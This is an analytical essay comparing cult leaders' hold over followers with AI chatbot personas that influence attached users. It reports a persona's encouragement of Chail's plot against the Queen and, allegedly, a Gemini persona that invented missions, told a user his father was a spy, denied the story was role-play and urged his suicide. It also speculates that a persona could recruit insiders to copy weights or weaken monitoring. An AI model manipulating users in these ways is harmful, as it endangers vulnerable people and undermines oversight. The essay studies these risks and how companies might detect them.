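Three psychiatrists gave evidence, and they disagreed about how ill Chail had been. Brown and Hafferty had each been responsible for his care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. Both thought he was psychotic at the time of the crime, meaning he had lost contact with reality. Hafferty thought the psychosis had critically impaired his judgement and his control over his actions.

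Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, considered Chail a lonely and naive young man looking for purpose and notoriety. He believed Chail knew that the voices he described were imaginary and that Sarai was software. He pointed to a message in which Chail wondered whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming.

They disagreed less about the chatbot's influence. Brown thought Chail would have been particularly vulnerable to Sarai's encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Blackwood didn't think Chail was psychotic, but he too thought Sarai's supportive replies might have strengthened Chail's intentions.

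Hilliard mostly preferred the evidence of the Broadmoor doctors. He found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December, that the illness could have begun as early as September, and that Chail had the delusion that he was communicating with an angel through the app and would join the angel after death. In hospital, Chail had said that Sarai and a female voice he had heard since childhood were the same person, so the app may have supplied new words for a figure he already imagined.

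But Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became psychotic, and Hilliard held that he still bore significant responsibility. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting with treatment at Broadmoor, and a further five years on licence. He reduced the terms because of Chail's mental disorder, age, remorse and guilty pleas, but did not separately reduce them for Sarai's encouragement.

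Chail would probably have gone to kill the Queen without Sarai, since he already had a motive, a target and a weapon, but the persona may have changed how he went about it. It may have made him more willing to die, since he told Brown that joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. According to his journal, Sarai also told him that his target would be at a castle, though Hilliard does not find that this determined where he went.

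Chail wrote that he had lied to pretty much everyone except Sarai. A friend who heard that he meant to kill the Queen could have argued with him or called the police. Sarai's most serious contribution may have been that it did neither in the three weeks after he told it.

### The missions near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. In August 2025 he began using Google's chatbot Gemini for video games, shopping and travel, and talked to it about his troubled marriage. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father, Joel, later found chat logs that came to about 2,000 printed pages. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that Joel filed a 42-page complaint against Google in a California federal court on 4 March 2026.

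The account of the missions comes mainly from that complaint, so it is allegation rather than established fact. Jargon (2026) reviewed chat transcripts for The Wall Street Journal, and *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* supports some of the account. On 12 August Gavalas started using a voice feature that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". He soon upgraded to a $250-a-month subscription. The complaint says Gemini then adopted a persona he had not asked for. He named it Xia, and it called him its husband and its king.

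The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* gives the fullest summary of the missions. The persona allegedly told Gavalas that it needed a physical body. In late September it said a humanoid robot was arriving by air and sent him to the storage centre to intercept the truck carrying it. It encouraged him to cause a "catastrophic accident" there that would destroy the evidence. Gavalas told Gemini he had gone there with knives, but no truck came. On 1 October it sent him back for a medical mannequin. The door code it had given him did not work, and it told him to withdraw.

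The persona also allegedly told Jonathan that federal agents were watching him and that his father, Joel, was working for a foreign intelligence service. Father and son were close and worked together every day, so Joel was well placed to notice that something was wrong. He recalls that Jonathan suddenly quit his job in late September and stopped communicating. If the persona did accuse Joel, it gave Jonathan a reason to avoid the person most likely to step in.

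According to the complaint, after the missions failed, the persona told Gavalas that they could be together only if he died. When he wrote that he was terrified, it kept encouraging him.

### Google's answer and the missing context

Google describes the conversation as fantasy role-play. It says Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. It also says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that AI models "are not perfect".

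The transcripts partly support both sides. Jargon found that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model in a fictional role-play, and that it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed. In their last conversation, Gemini directed him to a hotline a couple of times, but it had urged him on earlier that day. According to the complaint, he once asked directly whether this was a role-playing experience, and Gemini told him it was not.

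The complaint also alleges that his account was flagged for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, says it is unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached a human reviewer (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

Edelson describes Gavalas as a man with no history of mental illness. The Miami Herald found public records of a difficult year, in which he faced a domestic violence charge and the couple stopped paying their mortgage. The newspaper also notes that the complaint does not include full transcripts. Without them, it is hard to judge how much of the plot Gavalas contributed himself, since a user can suggest a rescue just by asking whether a chatbot is trapped.

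Whatever he contributed himself, it is very unlikely that he would have gone looking for a robot at that storage centre without Gemini. Gemini's role in his death is harder to judge, because divorce, debt and a criminal charge can all contribute to suicide. However, his last messages show that he was afraid to die, and the chatbot could have reinforced that fear instead of arguing against it.

### Was it like a leader's order?

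Sheela's plot to kill the prosecutor Charles Turner had a fixed target and working guns, and the commune stood to gain if it succeeded.

In Gemini's messages, the couple always had to be together, but the means changed from a robot to a mannequin to Gavalas's death. There is no sign that the robot or the mannequin was there to be taken, and a language model could not have moved into a mannequin taken from a storage room. Aum's kidnappers also improvised when their equipment failed, but they had a real victim to find. The alleged missions look more like episodes in a story that Gemini continued after each one failed.

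| Act | Who had the idea? | Would it have happened without the leader or chatbot? | Could the plan have succeeded? | Who stood to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot to kill Turner | Sheela | Probably not | Yes | The commune and its leaders |
| Chail's attempt on the Queen | Chail | Probably | Possibly, but the odds were poor | Nobody, though Chail hoped for revenge and a reunion with Sarai |
| Gavalas's missions | The persona, allegedly | Very unlikely | No | The persona, but only within the story |
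| Gavalas's death | The persona, allegedly | Uncertain | Not as a way to join the persona | Nobody |

A plan that is impossible to carry out can still lead to someone's death. The storage centre was a real building, and Edelson argues that finding real places at the addresses helped convince Gavalas that the rest was true. If an ordinary delivery truck had arrived while he was waiting with knives, its driver could have been in danger, even though the truck carried no robot.

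If Gemini had given similar errands to many unconnected users, that would support the suspicion that it really was trying to get a body, but the complaint concerns only one user. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told the Miami Herald that a chatbot is "not an entity with a self purpose or agenda". That is a general view of the technology, which one lawsuit couldn't prove or refute.

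### Killings in Connecticut, British Columbia and Florida

Three other cases from 2025 and 2026, all involving ChatGPT, ended in killings. The details that have emerged concern delusion, detection or help with planning more than obedience to a persona.

In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. O'Brien reports that her heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. If they are right, the chatbot mainly contributed to his belief that she was dangerous. A leader can also lead followers to attack an enemy by making that enemy seem dangerous, without ordering the attack, but a leader usually has a reason to choose that enemy. ChatGPT had nothing to gain from Adams's death. Whether Soelberg would have killed her anyway depends largely on how far his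 delusions had developed before he confided them to ChatGPT.

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in British Columbia in one of the worst school shootings in Canada's history. The previous June, OpenAI had identified her account for "furtherance of violent activities", banned it and considered alerting the police. She got around the ban with a second account. The case shows that a company can detect a dangerous user months in advance, but it does not establish that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting or that she would have acted differently without it. The ban removed one possible source of help, but it did not warn anyone near her.

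The third case is the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The alleged help resembles what a lieutenant gives, but the aim was the user's rather than a leader's. The strength of such a claim depends on whether the chatbot gave him something he could not easily have found elsewhere, and whether he had already decided to attack before he asked.

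None of these three accounts describes a persona recruiting someone to carry out its own goal. They still matter for judging the danger of chatbots, because a chatbot can contribute to a death by strengthening a delusion or helping with a plan, even without guru-like influence.

### Why didn't the reminders work?

Chail's and Gavalas's companions both told them they were talking to a machine. On 18 December Chail asked his companion, Sarai, how much of its love had been a lie, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. Gavalas's companion, Gemini, also stepped out of its role several times and then returned to it.

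Telling users that a chatbot is an AI does little to correct those who believe the AI is conscious. Gavalas thought Xia was a sentient AI held captive, so a reminder that it was an AI fitted his belief. A reminder that the missions were fiction would have contradicted that belief, but only while Gemini stayed out of the role-play.

Such corrections may not last, because Mehta and colleagues found that chatbots tend to stick to delusions they have endorsed. If a reminder is one message among thousands, far more of the text prompts the model to continue the story. Ending the role-play or starting a new conversation without the old memories might be more effective, though an attached user could experience that as losing a partner.

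This also affects how researchers should test how chatbots respond to users who voice violent plans. A test that sends one violent message and counts refusals could score a system well even if it refuses on the first day but goes along with the plan in the fifth week. A better test would run for weeks with memory and voice on, and record separately whether the chatbot proposed violence, encouraged it, helped with it or failed to object, as well as what happened after each refusal. Sarai would have passed on 11 December, when it told Chail that his purpose was to live, and failed on 22 December.

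### Who is liable?

English prosecutors could charge Chail but not the chatbot persona. A human leader who orders a killing can be convicted along with the followers, as Asahara was. When a chatbot is involved, families have instead sued the company that made it, usually claiming that the product was defective. They generally have to show that it was unsafe by design or lacked proper warnings, and that this caused the harm. Anyone suing over Chail's crime would have struggled to prove that the chatbot caused it, because he already had the plan and the crossbow.

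Joel Gavalas claims that Google designed Gemini to follow instructions and stay in character at the expense of safety. Google asked the court to dismiss the suit in mid-May 2026. Its main argument, according to *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (MLex, 2026), is that the claims are really about what Gemini said and therefore raise difficult questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. Google also argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

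The family's lawyers replied in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). The two sides were then still arguing over whether the case could go ahead.

An earlier ruling helps the family a little. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that free speech barred the suit, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

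That line would be difficult to draw in the Gavalas case. Google will want the court to focus on what Gemini said, since an instruction to drive to Miami is an idea expressed in words. The family will want the court to focus on Google's design choices. Google gave Gemini a lifelike voice and a memory of past conversations, and it could have made the chatbot abandon a role when a user seemed to be in danger.

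Plaintiffs can also claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. This claim depends more on what the company knew, so the alleged 38 flags on Gavalas's account would matter, as would OpenAI's decision to ban Van Rootselaar without telling the police. Lior said that courts had yet to decide whether AI companies owe users a duty to raise the alarm. Such a duty could save lives, but companies would have to judge which of many violent fantasies are plans, and report private conversations even when they might be wrong.

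Other suits rely on consumer protection or on newer laws. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the plaintiff's lawyers, describes a self-harm case that includes a claim under California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many of the first chatbot cases rest on legal theories that do not depend on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Many commentators had expected that law to be the main defence.

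On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* predicts that the law will stay unsettled until appeal courts rule on the constitutional questions.

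## How many users could be influenced in this way?

Rajneeshpuram had between 4,000 and 7,000 residents at its peak. By the end of 1985, about half of one per cent of the commune (25 people) were under indictment or had pleaded guilty. Adding the 400 or more foreign followers who reportedly applied for citizenship through sham marriages would raise the share to several per cent.

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. An OpenAI manager said in November that it had gained 200 million users in two months (IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026)). Half of one per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be six million people. Nowhere near that many have committed a crime for a persona, because a chatbot has a much weaker hold on its average user than the commune had on its residents, but even a tiny share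 of 1.2 billion people can be a large number.

Companion apps have fewer users. Replika's makers reported more than 40 million users in 2025 (cited in Moore et al.), though that figure may include people who no longer open the app. Adding up different companies' totals would count many people twice.

### How many users are attached?

The number depends mostly on what counts as using an AI companion. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) classifies 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet as having significant emotional or social involvement with AI. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world, and 33 per cent said they had an AI companion, according to a 404 Media article quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). But about 93 per cent also had at least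 one strong friendship in person, so most had someone who could talk them out of a dangerous plan. An estimated 8 per cent of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" each week.

None of these surveys measured devotion. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the research does not show true psychological attachment or a behavioural addiction.

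OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a much stricter definition. It estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups. If those rates still held, the two groups would now include 1.8 million and 840,000 people respectively.

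To get these figures, OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, then used a detection system to flag matches. For attachment, the signs included an exclusive bond with the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are strongly attached, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 999 people by mistake, more than half of everyone it flagged.

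The estimate also covers only one week. More people will be strongly attached at some point over a year, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many. Signs of psychosis do not show that ChatGPT caused it, since people who were already ill use chatbots too.

Independent researchers have mostly studied cases of harm, and they cannot calculate a rate from these without knowing the size of the user population the cases came from. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others close to the user. Of the 185 accounts, 102 involved delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious.

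### What did people do on Claude's advice?

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at what users let an AI decide for them. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

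One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test because each scale has only four levels. The researchers also looked for signs that users had acted, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

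| What the model found | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| User in severe distress or crisis | 1 in 300 conversations |
| Severe attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Severe dependence on Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| User treats Claude as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |
| User adopts a false belief and appears to act on it | 1 in 2,100 |
| User takes an action and later regrets it | 1 in 5,600 |

In the clearest cases of authority, users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for ordinary decisions. This comes closer to Weber's idea of obedience than a survey answer about companionship does. But the rate is probably too high, because the model also flagged many conversations in which users made Claude call them master.

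Most of the regretted actions involved sending family members or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted. One user complained, "you made me do stupid things". People who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues consider their rates for actions a lower bound because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

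These rates count conversations, not people. A user who calls Claude "Master" every day appears seven times in a week's data, so multiplying the rates by the number of users would not give the number of people affected. The rates also come from one company's chatbot, which people use heavily for programming.

In conversations with at least a moderate risk, users showed signs of action more often when they were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is consistent with devotion making people readier to act, though people in a crisis might be more likely both to become attached and to act rashly. The users had nearly always asked for direction themselves. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, and Claude as complying. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often a persona gives its user a task that serves the persona.

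### A rough calculation

The number of people who might do something costly or illegal for a persona in a year can be written as a product:

users × share strongly attached × share asked to act × share who comply

Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. OpenAI has measured the number of users and roughly measured attachment, but the last two shares are guesses.

The best evidence on compliance comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the control group, which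 suggests that people readily say they followed advice. More than 60 per cent reported following even high-stakes advice.

These people were getting help with their own problems, and the researchers had screened out harmful replies. Surely far fewer people would break the law for a chatbot if it asked them to. Even on ordinary matters, people do not follow AI blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

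The table therefore uses much lower values for compliance. The high value, 10 per cent, is about the share of Barker's workshop guests who joined the Unification Church. The high value for being asked is 1 per cent. Lopez's uncertain count of 10,000 spiral-persona cases would be close to that share of ChatGPT's attached users in late 2025. The low values are not based on evidence.

| Factor | Low | High | Basis |
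|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Measured |
| Strongly attached | 0.05% | 0.3% | Roughly measured: a third of OpenAI's rate, and double it |
| Asked to do something costly or illegal for the persona | 0.01% | 1% | Guess |
| Comply | 0.1% | 10% | Guess |
| **People who act in a year** | **0.06** | **3,600** | |

The low result means about one person every 17 years, and the high result is nearly the population of Rajneeshpuram. The low result is hard to believe if the allegations about Jonathan Gavalas are true, because he would be one such person in 2025. However, he used Gemini rather than ChatGPT.

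Better data on attachment would hardly narrow this range. Better data on the two guesses would narrow it enormously.

| What researchers establish | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.06 | 3,600 | 60,000 |
| Exactly 0.15% are attached | 0.18 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Exactly 0.1% are asked and 1% comply | 6 | 36 | 6 |

A company could search its own logs for a persona's uninvited requests to act and measure the share of users who received one. It is harder to measure how many users comply, because researchers cannot test this with real crimes and users who comply may not mention it in the chat.

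The calculation also assumes that personas make such requests independently. A hidden instruction from the company or an intruder could make every persona ask at once. Even with the low guess for compliance, 1,800 of the 1.8 million attached users would then do as asked.

### The rates can change quickly

Both sets of measurements describe models from late 2025. OpenAI published its measurements with an update to GPT-5 that, by its own estimate, cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by around 80 per cent. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations of this kind found 42 per cent fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. These figures measure the model's replies, so they don't show whether fewer users became attached.

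Safeguards can also fail in use. In tests reported by the Los Angeles Times in October 2026, ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers failed to alert parents (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Such a contact might have stopped Chail, but a user who thinks of the persona as a spouse to protect may not want to name anyone.

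Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over that period, most sharply around June 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that trained its model only to win approval might make the problem worse. In a separate test, the researchers used prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, then had a model that scores replies during training pick the best of up to 32 answers. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Ordinary training may therefore not make the problem much worse, but companies cannot rely on it to fix the problem.

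### Why are scattered followers weaker?

Even 3,600 people who obeyed a persona would have less power than a commune of that size, because they would be scattered. Sheela needed only about sixty voters to win control of Antelope, but they all had to live there. If everyone in a town of 10,000 used ChatGPT, OpenAI's rate would imply 15 attached users. With the high guesses for the last two factors, the expected number who would act is about one person for every 67 such towns.

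Rajneesh's followers could also move house when asked, share housing and check that the others had registered to vote. Chatbot users in different countries could do this only if someone chose a town and told them all to go there. Without that coordination, their numbers matter most for actions they can each take where they live, such as signing petitions, giving money or voting in a close national election.

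### One person in the right job

The total number of users who could be influenced doesn't show that some could have more effect than others. Scientology's Guardian's Office got most of its IRS papers through one clerk, Gerald Wolfe. The Office had to search for him, whereas a popular chatbot may already have emotionally attached users in government offices and technology companies, and they may have told it where they work.

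If an organisation's staff resembled ChatGPT's users in general, an agency of 5,000 people would have seven or eight who were strongly attached. Under the high guesses, the chance that any of them acted for a persona in a given year would be less than one in a hundred, but across a thousand such agencies the expected number who did so would be seven or eight. Officials and engineers may be less prone to attachment than other users, or more so if they work long hours with a chatbot.

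What influenced users could do depends on what they have access to. An engineer at an AI company might copy a model's weights, weaken its monitoring or change the hidden instructions that reach every user. An official might leak files or delay an investigation. Blake Lemoine's job at Google did not enable him to free LaMDA, but it brought his claims worldwide news coverage, whereas few people read the spiral personas' manifestos.

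Chatbots could also influence the public through politicians. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that members of the British House of Commons use chatbots to write speeches. Politicians can reject every word a chatbot drafts, but if it had a consistent slant, a few hundred of them could pass that slant on to the public without becoming attached to the chatbot or its persona.

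## How do covert operations by followers come to light?

The FBI could raid the Guardian's Office in July 1977 because Michael Meisner, an official there, had told prosecutors about the burglaries. Insiders also supplied much of the evidence about the poisonings and murder plots at Rajneeshpuram. An AI persona that got a user to commit a crime might have no human accomplice who could inform on it, but it would usually leave a written record of what it had said.

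### Michael Meisner's year in hiding

The facts agreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia record Meisner's movements almost day by day. After FBI agents questioned him in the courthouse library in June 1976, he flew to Los Angeles, where a secretary cut his hair and dyed it red. He shaved off his moustache and bought contact lenses. In July Kember promoted him to a national post.

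On 5 August a magistrate issued a sealed warrant for Meisner's arrest. The Guardian's Office learned of it from Sharon Thomas, its agent in the Justice Department. When FBI agents came looking for Meisner on 30 August, they warned the church's Washington office that hiding him would be a crime. The same day, Weigand sent Mary Sue Hubbard a plan to hide him abroad, but she thought he would be better "lost" in a large city.

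Meisner lost his new post and stayed in seven hotels and motels in about five weeks. His superiors told him to shave his head, have a tooth capped and wear shoes that changed his posture. They also misled investigators. A San Diego police lieutenant who belonged to the church said he had stopped Meisner there for a pedestrian offence, though Meisner had never been to the city. The church's Washington office gave the grand jury false samples of his handwriting.

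Under the cover-up plan, Wolfe would plead guilty first, and Meisner would then surrender and tell the same false story. By spring 1977 Meisner was tired of waiting and threatened to return to Washington alone. Heldt ordered staff to restrain and guard him. After the guards handcuffed and gagged him on 1 May, he decided to cooperate, and they gradually relaxed. On 29 May he jumped into a taxi, then took a bus to Las Vegas.

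Meisner was still committed to Scientology and wanted time to think, so he telephoned his colleagues the next day instead of going to the police. Heldt persuaded him to come back by promising to meet him that evening. When they met, Heldt told him that both Hubbards were working on his case. But Budlong had already decided that Meisner could not surrender until the IRS granted the church its tax exemption, and Mary Sue Hubbard warned him that if he escaped again he would be on his own.

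By mid-June Meisner had decided to confess, and he pretended to cooperate until his guards stopped staying overnight. At 6 a.m. on 20 June he left with a few clothes, took two buses to a bowling alley and made a collect call to a prosecutor in Washington. He gave the operator Wolfe's name in case the Guardian's Office had an agent in the prosecutor's office.

His colleagues looked for him in the law libraries of Los Angeles. After his surrender, he reassured them with a letter, postmarked San Francisco, saying that he only needed time alone. On 3 July Mary Sue Hubbard suggested working out how to "defuse him" if he turned traitor. The FBI searched the offices five days later.

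Meisner agreed to plead guilty to one conspiracy charge, which carried up to five years in prison, and to cooperate fully. He made this deal after surrendering, so it does not explain why he left. He had complained that nobody was looking out for his welfare, and he faced prison whichever story he told. The letters in which his superiors arranged his confinement support his account of it. His superiors had locked him up to keep him from exposing them, and this was probably the main reason he became a witness.

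### Who talked at Rajneeshpuram?

People outside the commune suspected the group long before anyone inside talked. On 28 February 1985, Oregon congressman Jim Weaver gave a speech in the House of Representatives that indirectly blamed the group for the salmonella outbreak and mentioned its well-equipped laboratory. According to The New Republic, the commune's mayor, David Knapp, responded by threatening that fifteen Oregonians would die for every follower killed in an attack on the group. Eight months later, Knapp agreed to testify for the prosecution.

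By then the leadership had split. The Oregonian describes a circle of wealthy disciples who gained Rajneesh's favour in the summer of 1985. One of the circle's leaders, Hasya, was married to Devaraj, the doctor whom Stork stabbed. In August the commune's clinic heavily drugged some of Sheela's enemies as a "rest cure". It falsely declared that others had AIDS and sent them to an isolation camp. When Sheela left in September, Hasya replaced her as Rajneesh's secretary, so the people now closest to him had good reason to expose Sheela. His public accusations probably also made it easier for followers to talk to the police without feeling that they were betraying him.

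Knapp left soon after Sheela. He secretly signed a plea deal on 28 October, the day after Rajneesh's arrest. Police logs in Renfrow's *Rajneeshpuram Investigation Events in Europe October 28* show that detectives began interviewing him the next morning and expected to continue into the following week. An officer had been listening to the commune's tapes and finding little, and Knapp pointed out a box that might contain something useful. By mid-November the police were checking his and Avalos's statements against other evidence, case by case.

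Knapp received two years in prison. He had been in the federal witness protection programme since he started helping with the cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The University of Oregon notes that a later history of the germ attacks relies heavily on what he and Avalos told the authorities.

The plot against Turner took longer to prosecute. Alma Peralta, Sheela's aide, contacted federal authorities from West Germany and provided key information in return for a light sentence. She, Knapp, Avalos, Langford and Caldwell all made deals and testified against Croft and Hagan. Canby explains that the deals required truthful testimony, but that several let the government alone decide whether a witness had broken the agreement. This gave those witnesses a reason to say what prosecutors hoped to hear.

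The five accounts were not entirely consistent, and Stork, who stayed in Germany, said neither Croft nor Hagan had been at the meeting where the plot began. But Stork was under indictment herself and refused to testify on the terms the other witnesses had accepted. The evidence for the wiretapping and the poisonings is stronger, because investigators also found the microphones and the laboratory's bacteria.

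### Deborah Layton's warning

An insider can also tell the truth in time and still fail to prevent a disaster. Deborah Layton, a trusted financial aide in Peoples Temple, fled Guyana in May 1978 with help from the American embassy. She feared that everyone at Jonestown would die. In a sworn statement that June, she described armed guards, censored letters and emergency drills called "white nights". During one drill, residents were told that a red liquid was poison and lined up to drink it. When they did not die, Jim Jones said it had been a test of loyalty.

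Layton's statement reached the State Department, and the San Francisco Chronicle reported her account. American officials who visited Jonestown that year met residents who said they were content, but Jones had prepared the residents for such visits. Congressman Leo Ryan took Layton seriously and flew to Guyana in November. On 18 November, Temple gunmen killed him and four other people at a nearby airstrip, and the mass deaths at Jonestown began within hours.

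Meisner's claims were easier to act on than Layton's because they concerned crimes that had already happened, and agents with a warrant could open the filing cabinets in Los Angeles. Layton was warning of something that might happen in a remote settlement in another country.

### How quickly should a secret leak?

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a formula for how long a conspiracy can stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives the chance of exposure as

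L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L is the probability of at least one leak within t years, N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that a given one of them reveals it in a year. The function exp(x) is e^x, where e is about 2.718. Since (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody leaks in a given year, the part in square brackets is the chance that somebody does. The formula uses this chance as the yearly rate of leaks.

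To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed scandals. The lowest value, about four in a million, came from PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 agency staff knew about it and that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half after six years. Far fewer people probably knew, so Grimes deliberately overstated how well people keep secrets.

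According to popular accounts, Operation Snow White had 5,000 agents. With N = 5,000 and p = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the chance that nobody leaks in a year is about 0.980, so the term in brackets is 0.0198. Multiplying by four years gives 0.079, which makes L 7.6 per cent.

The FBI raided the Guardian's Office about four years after Hubbard wrote the Snow White programme. That doesn't refute the formula, because events with an 8 per cent chance do happen, and we know about Snow White only because someone exposed it. But the real number of conspirators was probably much lower than 5,000, which makes the predicted chance even lower. The table also uses Grimes's highest estimate of p, from a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and a lower estimate would reduce the chance further.

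| People who know | Chance of a leak in four years, p = 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Chance of a leak in four years, p = 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 50, an illustrative inner circle | 0.08% | 5% |
| 1,050, about the full-time staff of the Guardian's Office | 1.7% | 60% |
| 5,000, the popular figure | 7.6% | 94% |

The value chosen for p can therefore change the estimated chance of exposure from unlikely to nearly certain. Grimes's formula also excludes discovery by outsiders, so it leaves out much of what happened in these cases. A librarian, for example, set off the investigation of Snow White. The risk of discovery by outsiders depends on how often burglars enter buildings, as well as on how many people know the secret.

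The formula also gives every conspirator the same chance of talking every year, regardless of what has happened. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses the model again, calls this process "memoryless". Meisner was very unlikely to talk in 1974 but had decided to by June 1977. Conspirators also don't decide independently. Once Knapp had made a deal, anyone he might name had more to lose by staying silent. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the model for groups whose size varies, but this solves neither problem.

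Finally, the formula assumes that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, but Layton's was not. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that even confessions often fail to establish that a conspiracy took place. He also objects that nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed secret, so the three exposed ones may be a misleading sample. The people who revealed those three, including Edward Snowden in the PRISM case, worked for the institutions but had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Meisner had, so p may measure a different kind of leak from his.

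### Who would expose an AI working through users?

Suppose an AI persona persuades a government clerk to copy confidential files. She may be the only person who knows why. She could confess, but she would have no superiors like Weigand or Kember to testify against, so prosecutors would have less reason to offer her leniency. There would also be no rival faction waiting to take over.

Her confession would also expose only her own case. One strange conversation could be a malfunction or a story the user had encouraged. Only matching transcripts from several unconnected users would suggest that a model was pursuing the same goal with all of them.

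Companies are best placed to find such a pattern because they can search many users' conversations at once. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations shows that such a search can be done at scale. OpenAI detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account months before she killed eight people, which shows that a company can also identify one dangerous user.

Relatives usually see only one person's chats, often too late. Joel Gavalas found his son's chats after his son had died. Laura Reiley wrote in The New York Times in August 2025 about her daughter Sophie Rottenberg, who had died by suicide that winter. Five months after her death, her parents discovered that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry. Harry had encouraged her to seek help but could not alert anyone who might have stepped in.

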